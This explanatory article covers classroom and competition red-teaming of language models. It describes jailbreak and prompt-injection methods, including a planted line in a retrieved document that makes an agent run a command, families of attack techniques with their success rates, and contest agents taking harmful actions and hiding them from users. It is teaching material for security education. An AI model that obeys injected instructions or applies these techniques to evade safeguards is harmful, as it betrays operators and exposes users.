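# Classroom red-teaming and jailbreak exercises on language models

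## Refusals, jailbreaks and red-teaming exercises

A classroom red-teaming exercise is an assignment in which students attack an AI system, with permission, to learn how it fails. The system is usually a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text, and most often a chat model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some assignments ask students to write prompts that get past the model's safeguards, meaning any training, instructions or filters meant to stop it from giving harmful output. Others ask them to plant instructions in a document that the model will read, or to retrain a copy of the model until it stops refusing requests.

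### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model learns to refuse requests after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in raw text from the internet. A pretrained model can continue either a recipe or a threat. Its developer then changes how it responds through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, illustrates the usual sequence with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People write ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People also compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores.

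A refusal is a model's answer declining a request that its developer trained it not to fulfil. The model learns to refuse when the people who write and compare answers for its training favour a polite no over, for example, instructions for a bomb. Because refusing is a learned tendency and not a rule the software looks up, the wording of a request can matter as much as its content. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model, involving a request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request was phrased as a dry engineering problem, but refused to give the same details when it was phrased a little more bluntly.

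OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 in response. The new method, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions, gives each answer to a safety-related request a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, *h* × *s*, so a clearly unsafe answer, with *s* = 0, gets no reward however useful it is. For example, a curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.2. A detailed, borderline answer might score 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details might score 1 and 0.6, giving the highest reward of the three, 0.6. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, a model trained this way was safer than a matched refusal-trained model when the request could be innocent or malicious, and about equally safe when the request was openly malicious. Researchers are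 still working on how models phrase refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to keep a model's refusals in place while steering their text towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Exercises are harder to run with newer models because it is less clear whether an attack has worked. Older models either complied or apologised, so a student could tell at once. A student who gets a cautious general overview from a newer model may not have bypassed any safeguards.

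### The layers around the model

Training is only one safeguard, and a harmless example helps show where the others are. Suppose a public library sets up a chatbot to help patrons find books. As a game, the librarian gives it a secret word, "marigold", that it must not reveal. Security teachers would call revealing the word a stand-in, or proxy goal, because it is a harmless output that takes the place of a harmful one.

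The librarian puts the secret word, "marigold", and the instruction to keep it secret in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model and comes before the user's messages. The model's developer has trained it to decline when a user asks for something the operator has marked as confidential. The librarian can also add an input filter, a separate program that reads each patron's message before the model does and blocks those that ask for the word. An output filter blocks any reply that contains the word. If it checks only for that exact spelling, a reply that gives a good hint will still get through.

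Commercial filters are more sophisticated than that, and they can affect what a user sees more than the model's training. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about topics such as cyberattacks and pass them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders with some of those safeguards lifted. By September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 was on general sale while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners. Anthropic notifies Fable users when a classifier steps in. Where an application gives no such notice, a student whose attack fails can only guess which layer stopped it.

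Fable is a hosted model, which means that a company runs it and users access it over the internet under the company's terms. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change locally. A teacher who runs an open-weight model on a school computer has only the safeguards trained into it and any filters the teacher adds.

### Three ways to get the word out

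A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A patron who coaxes "marigold" out of the library's chatbot has jailbroken it. The patron only needs to be able to send messages, which NIST calls query access. The jailbreak doesn't change the model, so the next patron meets the same chatbot. The word is older than chatbots. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes early iPhone owners who jailbroke their phones to change the background image or install pirated software.

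Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. Minor ones get past a filter but reach only something probably harmless, narrow harmful ones unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a wide range. Minor jailbreaks exist because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many innocent requests as a safety margin. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and restored access to Fable on 1 July. Its tests showed that weaker models could do the same things, and it classed the bypass as minor. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and it concedes that the industry has no agreed scale of severity, though it is drafting one with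 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

The second way to get the secret word is to plant an instruction in something the chatbot reads, without talking to the chatbot at all. Suppose the library lets its chatbot read reviews posted by patrons, and somebody posts a review of a gardening book with an instruction buried in it to disclose the word. When another patron asks about roses, the chatbot retrieves the review and ends its reply with "marigold". This is called prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Here the attacker is a third party, and the user is a bystander and often the victim. The attacker needs control of something the model reads, which NIST calls resource control, and changes nothing else. The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. NIST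 compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker has typed into a form.

Unlike a jailbreak prompt, fine-tuning away refusals alters the model. Someone downloads the open-weight model that the library uses and trains the copy further until it no longer refuses. If that copy is then given the librarian's system prompt, a patron can get the word by asking for it. The attacker needs what NIST calls model control, which comes with downloadable parameters and sometimes with a company's paid fine-tuning service. The change affects every later conversation with that copy but leaves the library's original as it was. An output filter outside the model would still catch the word, but someone running the copy at home has no reason to install one.

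Writers do not use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" consistently. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. By his definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text from somebody else, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. On that reading our coaxing patron is doing prompt injection, because the secret is in the librarian's prompt. NIST would allow "direct prompt injection" for the same act, and it treats a jailbreak as any direct attack by the main user that aims to get round restrictions on output. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, instead distinguish the terms by whether the attacker disguises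 malicious instructions as innocent input. No definition removes the overlap, so the useful question for a teacher is who the attacker is. "Jailbreak" is the plainer word when the attacker is the person typing, and "prompt injection" is the term for an attack that arrives in material somebody else wrote.

### Where red teaming comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red was the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, using teams that played the attacker against classified systems, and by the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" of experts to test their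 defences. Security teachers and hobbyists also made the work into a game called capture the flag, in which players break into deliberately weak systems and prove it by retrieving a hidden string of text, or flag, like the library's secret word.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting screenshots of what they had got it to say. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of them that December and January, including researchers, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The interviewees had no settled name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, only four called it red teaming, and others suggested scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming" themselves, partly because the people they met were testing limits without malice. They also noted that these people needed only to know a language, whereas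 attacking earlier machine-learning systems had taken technical skill. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

Professionals still disagree about what counts as red teaming. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes it as imitating real attacks on whole systems, which goes beyond testing the safety of the model alone. Some practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while another compared it to content moderation. Majumdar and colleagues define it most broadly, as critical thinking about an entire project from the first proposal onwards, and they object to treating it as a hunt for flags. Most classroom exercises would look narrow by that standard.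 A student who extracts "marigold" has tested a chatbot but has not asked why the library gave it a secret to keep. The objection is fair, and a good assignment can partly address it by having students write about the system as well as the attack.

### What makes it a classroom exercise

A classroom red-teaming exercise is a bounded task in which people have permission to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. It has a bounded target, a stated goal and a learning aim.

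Permission to attack a system has to come from whoever controls it. The hobbyists of 2022 had none, which is the main reason their practice is a poor template for homework. A teacher can permit attacks on a chatbot the teacher runs, but cannot give permission on a company's behalf. A company may grant permission itself or offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish good-faith research that would otherwise break its terms.

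The target is the model or application that students are told to attack, and everything else is off limits. For example, students may be allowed to attack a library's chatbot but not the borrowing records on the same server.

Students who have a goal know when they have finished, but the goal also shapes what they try. Inie and colleagues wonder whether it influenced players' strategies in HackAPrompt, a competition in which players almost always had to extract one fixed phrase. A person, a rule or another model must then judge whether an attack succeeded. A rule is enough for detecting a secret word, but it is a weaker choice for harmful text because, as Purpura and colleagues point out, matching keywords gives no insight into what a reply means.

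With a judge in place, a teacher can report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, but the figure means little without its unit. If 20 students make ten attempts each, and 15 of them get the model to reveal the word exactly once, the rate is 7.5% per attempt, 75% per student and 100% per goal, since the word was the only goal.

Classroom exercises differ from public red-teaming challenges because their aim is learning. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming as members of the public attacking AI systems under controlled conditions, to widen the range of risks that expert testers cover. Organisers run these events to find flaws. A classroom exercise can succeed even if the chatbot's flaws are never fixed, as long as the students understand them.

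Some cases only partly fit the definition. For example, a homework sheet might tell a student to jailbreak a commercial chatbot at home. The exercise has a goal and something to learn, and the sheet may even name the product, but the company has not agreed to it and the teacher cannot consent on its behalf. Unless the provider's terms or a research programme cover the work, it is an unauthorised attack. Using an open-weight model on a school machine, under a licence that allows the exercise, largely avoids the problem.

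A student who hides instructions in an essay so that an automated grader will award a high mark is carrying out a textbook prompt injection, in which the teacher is the user and the essay is the poisoned document. This is cheating, because the student is manipulating the grader without permission to get a better grade. The same technique becomes an exercise when the teacher sets up a practice grader whose marks don't count and invites the class to fool it. A Duke University assignment similarly made a grading chatbot the target.

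A demonstration is harder to classify. A teacher projects a chatbot on the wall, extracts the secret word in front of the class and explains how it happened. This has all four features in the definition, but the students have attacked nothing. The definition assumes that the learners do the attacking, and it is better to state this. A demonstration is therefore a lesson about red teaming rather than an exercise. It is easier to run safely, because one adult controls every message and can rehearse the output beforehand. However, evidence that students learn from attacking a model would not show that they learn from watching. If the class proposes the attacks and the teacher only types them in, the activity counts as an exercise.

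## What students attack in course assignments

In course materials, students attack four main kinds of target: a chatbot the teacher builds, the university's own AI assistant, a company's hosted model, and an open-weight model that runs locally. These overlap because a teacher can build a chatbot on either a hosted model or an open-weight one.

### Choosing the target

Many teachers build their own chatbot so that they can decide what it hides and how weakly it protects that information. In George Washington University's *AI Application Security Lab*, students attack a study assistant that looks up answers in a small set of documents, some of which are internal and contain obviously fake secrets. The instructor deliberately left a flaw in the search filter, which ranks internal documents lower but doesn't exclude them. The assistant uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024,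 and runs in Google Colab, which gives students access to a graphics processor through their browser. The model takes three to five minutes to download, and the university doesn't have to buy access to a hosted one.

An open-weight model also makes results easier to repeat, because a downloaded file stays the same unless someone changes it. Some students can run such a model on their own laptops. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), the smaller of OpenAI's two GPT OSS models runs in 16 GB of memory.

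Students who attack an easy target may conclude that every AI system is this easy to break. Willison (2026) describes an email-reading assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions not to reveal secrets or obey commands in emails. It withstood 6,000 attempts, although he warns that this doesn't guarantee it would withstand the next one. If a class of 30 made ten attempts each, all 300 might fail. That would be realistic, but it would teach beginners little about how attacks work.

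A commercial product also belongs to somebody else. *LLM Security — Offensive* (2026), a lesson in the Tools in Data Science course at IIT Madras in India, tells students to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. A campus assistant raises the same problem, since the teacher usually doesn't run it and other people depend on it. One compromise is to attack a replica. In May 2026, EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for university technology staff, ran a training session in which participants attacked university chatbots inside a cyber range, a closed lab for practising attacks.

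| Target | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Teacher's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own chatbot | Medium: a real model guarding an invented secret | Small fees for a hosted model, or computing time for a local one | Good while the model underneath stays the same | High: instructions, filters, secret and logs |
| Campus assistant | High: students and staff rely on it | Often nothing extra for the class | Poor: the university can change it at any time | Low, unless the university cooperates |
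| Company's hosted model | High, including commercial filters | Subscription or a fee per message | Depends on whether the company offers fixed versions | Low: the company sets the safeguards and the terms |
| Local open-weight model | Medium: real products use such models, but often with extra filters | Free download, but students need suitable hardware | Best, if the class keeps the same files and settings | Highest: the teacher can even retrain it |

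A teacher's own chatbot, built on an open-weight model, is one of the best targets for a first assignment. Stronger targets make more sense once students can recognise a failed attack and say something useful about it.

### A chatbot that sets the grade

Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, built a chatbot instructed not to give A's. In her assignment, Hack Your Grade, students have to get one anyway. A student might ask for an A and get a 75, then push again and get a 78. Bent explains in an interview published by OpenAI that the chatbot's final number is the student's grade for the assignment.

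Some students relied on persistence, or described their effort and accomplishments. Others tried what Bent calls prompt injection, such as giving the chatbot a different role or asking it to work out a sum whose answer was a higher mark. The app runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Bent says the technical side was simple, and that the system prompt and the learning goal mattered most.

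Stanford's language processing course, CS 224N, makes success easier to check by having students extract secret passwords. In its assignment *LLM Evals* (2026), each student attacks three models, G, H and I, each with a password in its system prompt. The staff wrote the prompts to make H harder to break than G, and I harder than H. Some of the models may give false answers about the password, so students get a function that tests whether they have the right one. The passwords differ from student to student, so a classmate's answer is useless, although a classmate's prompt might still work.

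A student could work out the passwords from the checking function's code without attacking any model. The staff treat that as an honour code violation, and they run the submitted prompts to see whether the prompts extract the passwords.

### From an image classifier to the campus assistant

Students in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), taught by Yu-Xiang Wang, were scheduled to attack an image classifier on Tuesday 21 October and try to jailbreak TritonGPT, the campus assistant, on Thursday 23 October. Each class lasted 80 minutes.

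An image classifier turns the numbers that make up a picture into a label such as "cat". On Tuesday students wrote code that changes those numbers slightly to make the label wrong. Attacks of this kind use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. In the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

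x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ is the altered one and *L* is the error. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2. No pixel changes by more than 2, so a person would hardly notice, but the classifier may now label the image a dog.

Thursday's attack was less tidy because text comes in whole tokens, so a student can't change a word slightly the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. Someone typing into a campus assistant also can't see the model's gradients, so the students had to choose their words and watch the replies. Doing both attacks in one week is a better lesson than doing either alone because it shows how much an attack depends on the attacker's access.

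The class also discussed whether a defence could likewise be adapted from images to text. Randomised smoothing protects an image classifier by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking a majority vote on the label. In his slides for the Thursday class, *Jailbreaking and Prompt Injection*, Wang (2025) asks students what would count as noise in a sentence and how to take a majority vote over several pieces of text. He then introduces SmoothLLM, a 2023 method that adapts the idea to prompts.

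The course gave no separate mark for jailbreaking TritonGPT. Attendance and participation together were worth 5% of the grade, homework 40%, and the project and final quiz 25% each. A student who failed to jailbreak the assistant therefore had little to lose, which makes sense when the teacher doesn't control how hard the target is. The university decides whether a course may attack a campus system.

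### Building an application and then poisoning it

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University taught in spring and autumn 2024. Students first compare models, then build applications with them, study how to attack such applications, and finally test whether models can do security work such as finding bugs. The slides, exercises and code are public.

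Students move from building to attacking with an exercise on a database agent. An agent is a model that can plan steps and use tools, and this one can run database commands. It can look up a user's stored password hash when asked in plain English, but it can also delete the whole table of users. Students then work with a safer version that can run only one kind of lookup and accepts only usernames made of letters and numbers. This fix limits what the agent can do, so it doesn't depend on the model following safety instructions.

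In the security part of the course, students carry out a prompt injection on a review site and attack other vulnerable applications on practice levels from PortSwigger, a web security company. They also jailbreak models and extract system prompts in custom exercises. The last exercise combines several weaknesses and gives students an agent with tools for searching a set of documents and running commands on a computer.

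In one example, someone has planted an instruction in a document about Bulbasaur, a Pokémon. When a user asks an innocent question about Bulbasaur, the search tool finds the document, and its text goes into the agent's working notes. The planted line looks like one of the agent's own planned actions, so the agent runs it. The command in this example only fetches Portland State's home page, but a real attacker could choose a much more harmful one.

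This exercise shows students more than a secret-word game can, because the harm comes from a command the application runs rather than from text the model writes. The application neither cleans up the retrieved text nor checks commands before running them, so there are also two places to fix the flaw.

The drawback is that students must understand how the application works before they can follow the poisoned document through it. Feng's *Generative Security Applications* lists a weekly session of 3 hours and 40 minutes, but a single guest lesson would have to start with something simpler.

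### Testing a model as a regulator might

In a winter 2025 group project for Stanford's CS 121, *Equity and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, students test one or more AI models by hand and run an automated evaluation. Cynthia Bailey, the instructor, modelled the project on policy proposals that would require such tests before a developer could get a licence, a voluntary certificate or a government contract.

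Chatting with a model and running automated tests can reveal different problems. Suppose a group wants to know whether a model gives worse career advice to people with certain names. While chatting with it, the students might notice that it suggests less ambitious jobs to one person. They could then write 200 questions that differ only in the name and have a program compare the answers to see whether the pattern holds. However, the program will miss any problem the students didn't think to test for.

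Students present their hypotheses, methods, results and analysis. They also have to consider how practical these evaluations are and how much they can establish about safety and fairness. CS 121 therefore partly addresses the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that red teaming has become too narrow. A group that fails to break the model could still learn why a government should be careful about relying on a passing result.

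### What a complete brief contains

An assignment brief sets out what students should attack, leave alone and hand in. A complete brief includes a threat model, the allowed access, an attempt limit, a log, an explanation of the failure, a proposed defence and a retest, but few real briefs include all seven.

A threat model is a short account of who might attack a system, how they could reach it and what must not happen. The lab sheet *LLM Red-Teaming* has students list the tools and sensitive data of a chatbot they have built, along with the rules that must always hold. For the library chatbot that hides the word "marigold", the attacker might be a patron who can send messages and post book reviews, and the rule is that the word must never appear in a reply.

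An assignment brief should list the marking system and other people's accounts among the things that are off limits. *Introducing Students to AI Evaluators* explains that Anand, who teaches the Tools in Data Science course, uses a language model to mark projects because he has more than 1,000 students a term. He invited students to convince the model that their work was good. *A Post-mortem Of Hacking Automated Project Evaluation* describes how some went further. One student's project stole the access keys of anyone who ran it. Another project gave the student who wrote it access to Anand's computer, and the student changed marks there. Anand called it a good hack, but he spent more than a day re-running every evaluation.

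An attempt limit matters because a model's responses are partly random. If a prompt works 5% of the time, a student who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. But a strict limit discourages experimenting. *LLM Security, Writing Attack Prompts*, a copy of a UC Berkeley lab, offers a sensible compromise by letting students practise freely on a mock-up with an invented key, then submit two attacks for staff to run against hidden targets.

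The log should record the date, the model and its settings, and each prompt and reply, including failed attempts. GWU requires at least three documented attempts: one direct request for protected material, one attempt to bypass a guardrail, and one that uses a retrieved document. Students then explain whether the fault lay in the prompt, the trust placed in retrieved text, or the handling of the output. They also propose at least two defences, but fixing and retesting the assistant is optional.

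*Red-Team Your Own LLM API* (2026), another Tools in Data Science lab, centres on retesting. Over four or five hours, students build a weak service, attack it, strengthen it and show which defence stopped each attack. They save the attacks as automatic tests to catch any later change that brings back an old weakness.

A retest should also check that the application still works. In November 2025, Anand had his students write one system prompt to protect a code word and one user prompt to extract it. The assignment brief, *LLM Analysis Quiz* (2025), limited each prompt to 100 characters. According to *The Command Paradox*, an analysis of the results, 730 defences were tested against 732 attacks on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the code word leaked in 3.3% of the 534,360 pairings. The ten defences that never leaked it made the model refuse to engage, mostly by giving a fixed reply to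 every message. A defence like that would stop a library chatbot from helping people find books.

### Grading success or explanation

Hack Your Grade rewards only success, and there is a good case for that. Bent says the real grade raises the stakes enough for students to care, while the exercise stays bounded and playful. The scale also gives partial credit, since a student who moves the chatbot from 75 to 78 has partly succeeded, and Bent doesn't have to mark the work herself.

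A grade from the chatbot can't show what a student understood. Suppose one student pastes in a friend's prompt and immediately gets an A, while another tries ten approaches, works out which kinds of argument change the grade, and ends with a 78. The second student has probably learned more, despite the lower grade.

Anand's exercise suggests that copying is a real concern. Attacks that several students submitted succeeded in 7.6% of pairings, compared with 3.1% for original ones. Students may have chosen good attacks to copy, so this doesn't show that copying itself helped, but marks based on success would reward copying either way. The scores also did little to separate students. Nearly 60% of the class won between 40% and 50% of their contests, because almost every defence held and most attacks failed.

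GWU grades students largely on explanation. Each of the three kinds of attack is worth 20 points, with credit for reasoning about why it succeeded or failed. Root causes and defences are worth 25 points, and documentation, honest evidence and disclosure of AI help are worth the last 15, so a student can do well without a fully successful attack. University of Colorado Denver's *Prompt Injection & Jailbreaking* includes an exercise with no live target, in which students classify an attack, discuss why it might work and suggest a defence.

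A convincing explanation of why a prompt worked may be wrong, and a chatbot can write one in seconds. Stanford's hardest password question partly addresses this by requiring students to submit a successful prompt, their reason for thinking it works, and two failed prompts that used different strategies. A teacher could also have students change one feature of a successful prompt, predict the result, and then run the new version several times. If a student is right that the role-play matters, for example, the attack should fail more often without it.

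Bent's rule is defensible for a small, playful assignment. If the assignment counts for much of the course grade, most of the marks should go to the log and the explanation, with a few for success. Bent already uses a suitable format, the reflection. Duke University's *Pushing Boundaries* (2025) describes how she accepts reflections as writing, videos or code demonstrations and marks their content over their grammar. Adding a reflection to Hack Your Grade would let the student stuck on 78 show work that the chatbot's score didn't count.

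### When the target changes in mid-term

A hosted target can change while students are still working on it. During 2025, UC San Diego switched TritonGPT's default model from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Scout and then to GPT OSS, according to its *TritonGPT Feature Updates*. On 24 November, the university released a new interface and added GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, four days after the DSC 291 project update was due and two weeks before the final reports were due. A team that tested TritonGPT for both deadlines could have been comparing different systems without realising it.

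TritonGPT users can choose their model, so two students could send identical prompts even on the same day and get different results for that reason alone. The log therefore needs to include the names of both the model and the assistant.

An assignment's difficulty can change with the model even if the system prompt stays the same. GWU's *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio* (2026) notes that its guardrails are in the prompt templates, and that swapping the model changes how well the same guardrail holds. If Bent moved Hack Your Grade from GPT-4o mini to a much stronger model, students could find it far harder to get an A than those who attacked it the week before.

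The simplest protection is to use a fixed version of a model, or a local copy, for anything that affects grades. A university may be able to help. UC San Diego, for example, has a gateway that gives programs access to particular models, with keys that control access and usage limits. A class could use that instead of the live assistant, although a named model there can still change or disappear.

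If the target changes, the teacher should re-run a few saved attacks to see whether the difficulty has shifted, and tell the class the date of the change. Staff should grade work from before that date using the log. Re-running a prompt weeks later is a poor test of a student's honesty, even when the model hasn't changed. If a prompt works 60% of the time, one re-run will wrongly fail four honest students in ten. Allowing three tries and accepting any success cuts that to about 6%, but only if staff test the same model the students attacked.

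## Competitions and what counts as a successful attack

Competitions use many of the same tasks as coursework, but they rank the players, so the organisers have to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack. A teacher can settle a doubtful case by talking to the student, but that is harder when hundreds of strangers are competing for a cash prize.

### Levels, duels and arenas

The simplest competitions have levels. Players start with a weakly protected chatbot, and each success gives them access to a harder one. *Introducing "AI Unlocked"* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a game in which players get through three virtual rooms by talking a chatbot called SAIGE into revealing secret phrases. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) has three acts that unlock in order and $100,000 in prizes. Levels suit beginners because most succeed early. However, a student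 stuck on the second level never sees the third, so a teacher might open every level for the last part of a lesson.

In an attack-and-defence contest, each team protects its own application while trying to break the other teams' applications. SecDim's *AI Wargame*, a contest for the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026, gives players points both for fixing weaknesses in AI applications and for hacking other players. The organiser must keep checking that every application still performs its intended task, because otherwise the best defence is to refuse every request, as in Anand's class.

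An organiser can also supply the defences and let everyone attack. Microsoft did this in LLMail-Inject, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 as an official competition of an academic machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) lists defences that include a way of marking retrieved text as data, a classifier that looks for prompt injections, and a language model acting as a judge.

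A public arena lets anyone who meets the entry rules attack a range of models, usually for prizes. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' association GSMA, players rotate between models in timed sessions, and whoever completes the most tasks wins. Failed attempts carry no direct penalty, but the success rate breaks ties, so a player who tries wild ideas could lose to one who completes as many tasks with fewer failures.

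### The Gray Swan Arena

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs a public arena with money from several AI developers. Its first competition, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000, and Gray Swan counted 631 participants and 100,000 attempts on 25 models. In an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalled that clever players could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top player was a lawyer from Melbourne.

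Fredrikson says attacking has since become more technical, because the targets are now agents and an attacker may have to plant text on a website for an agent to find. Fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026, partly to bring in newcomers. It now has training certificates and beginner challenges that stay open between major competitions. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, though he has a business reason to encourage recruits.

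The relaunch came with Indirect Prompt Injection Black, a contest in prompt injection against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Safeguards stay on in the public models, and the attacks take place in simulated environments. A human must operate each agent under test. Gray Swan bars people from this contest and future ones if they ignore an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

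In 2025, the Arena's general rules let each person register only once and banned automated tools. Gray Swan also required entrants to be at least 18, excluded people in five countries, and took an irrevocable licence to use whatever entrants submitted. The age limit alone would have kept out most school pupils, so teachers would need to check the current terms before entering a class.

### The Sapienza challenge

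At Sapienza University of Rome, 48 students on a master's course in AI and robotics each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model that the university had developed. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues divided the students into groups and gave them nine tasks in three areas (*Guarding the Guardrails*). Some students tried to make the model show gender or ethnic bias or reveal private data. Others tried to make it give dangerous information or invent facts. The rest tried to make it break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt, reveal a hidden word or disclose part of the prompt itself.

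The students worked mostly in Italian and had to attack by writing prompts. They couldn't run programs that search for a working prompt, but they could try trigger phrases that such programs had found in earlier research. They produced 1,364 conversations, about 28 per student, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them (13.6%).

Giarrusso and colleagues then labelled each conversation by how the attack was meant to work. They sorted the techniques into seven families, shown in the first seven rows below.

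| Type of attack | What the student does | Successes / conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Builds up misleading or escalating context during the conversation | 34 / 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or presents the request as a story or research | 105 / 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, insists or threatens | 36 / 250 | 14.4% |
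| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task | 38 / 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Gives instructions that compete with the safeguards | 74 / 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority | 11 / 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 13 / 139 | 9.4% |
| Ready-made triggers | Uses a phrase that a program found earlier | 12 / 51 | 23.5% |
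| No technique | Simply asks | 7 / 110 | 6.4% |

The table is a useful checklist for a class that keeps trying the same idea, but it doesn't reliably show which technique works best. Many conversations combined several techniques and appear in more than one row. The tasks also varied a lot in difficulty. Students broke the arbitrary rule in 48% of their attempts, so any technique they used often on that task would look more effective than it was. A fair comparison would assign techniques to students at random within each task. Even then, results from one small model might not apply to a larger one.

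### Attempts, students and goals

An attack succeeds when a named judge decides that it followed the rules and achieved the stated goal. To calculate a success rate, the organiser must also define what counts as one attempt.

A published success rate can change severalfold depending on whether it counts every attempt or only those submitted for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an earlier Gray Swan contest with 464 participants and 13 models from 2025 or before. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if the reply looked promising. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission.

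The measured success rate also depends on what the attacker has to achieve. In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, did both in 8.5% of attempts, but it took the harmful action in about 16%. Ignoring concealment would have nearly doubled its reported rate.

Results also depend on whether success is counted by attempt or by scenario. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in that contest, succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but players broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

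An invented class shows why. Suppose 40 students attack the library chatbot to get one secret word. Each student has 25 tries, and each try has a 0.5% chance of success whatever happened on the others. If *p* is the chance of success on one try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 25, a student has about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once. The class makes 1,000 tries in total, which gives it a 99.3% chance of getting the word at least once. On average, five tries will succeed, spread over four or five students. The teacher could then truthfully report a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, about 12% per student or 100% per goal.

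The formula assumes that all tries are independent and equally likely to work. Students learn from their failures, so their later tries are more likely to work. They also repeat themselves, and rewording a failed idea is less likely to work than trying a new one. If the whole class sends the same prompt to a model that always gives the same reply, 1,000 tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

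Students also differ in skill. Suppose two of the 40 have a 10% chance on each try and the other 38 have no chance. The average success rate is still 0.5% per attempt, and the class is still more than 99% likely to get the word. But on average, fewer than two students will succeed, instead of nearly five.

Success is similarly uneven in real contests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 red teamers sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and that 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Each person sent over 1,200 messages on average. If everyone had sent that many, with an independent 2.8% chance each time, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people (26%) did. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, and some models were much harder to break than others.

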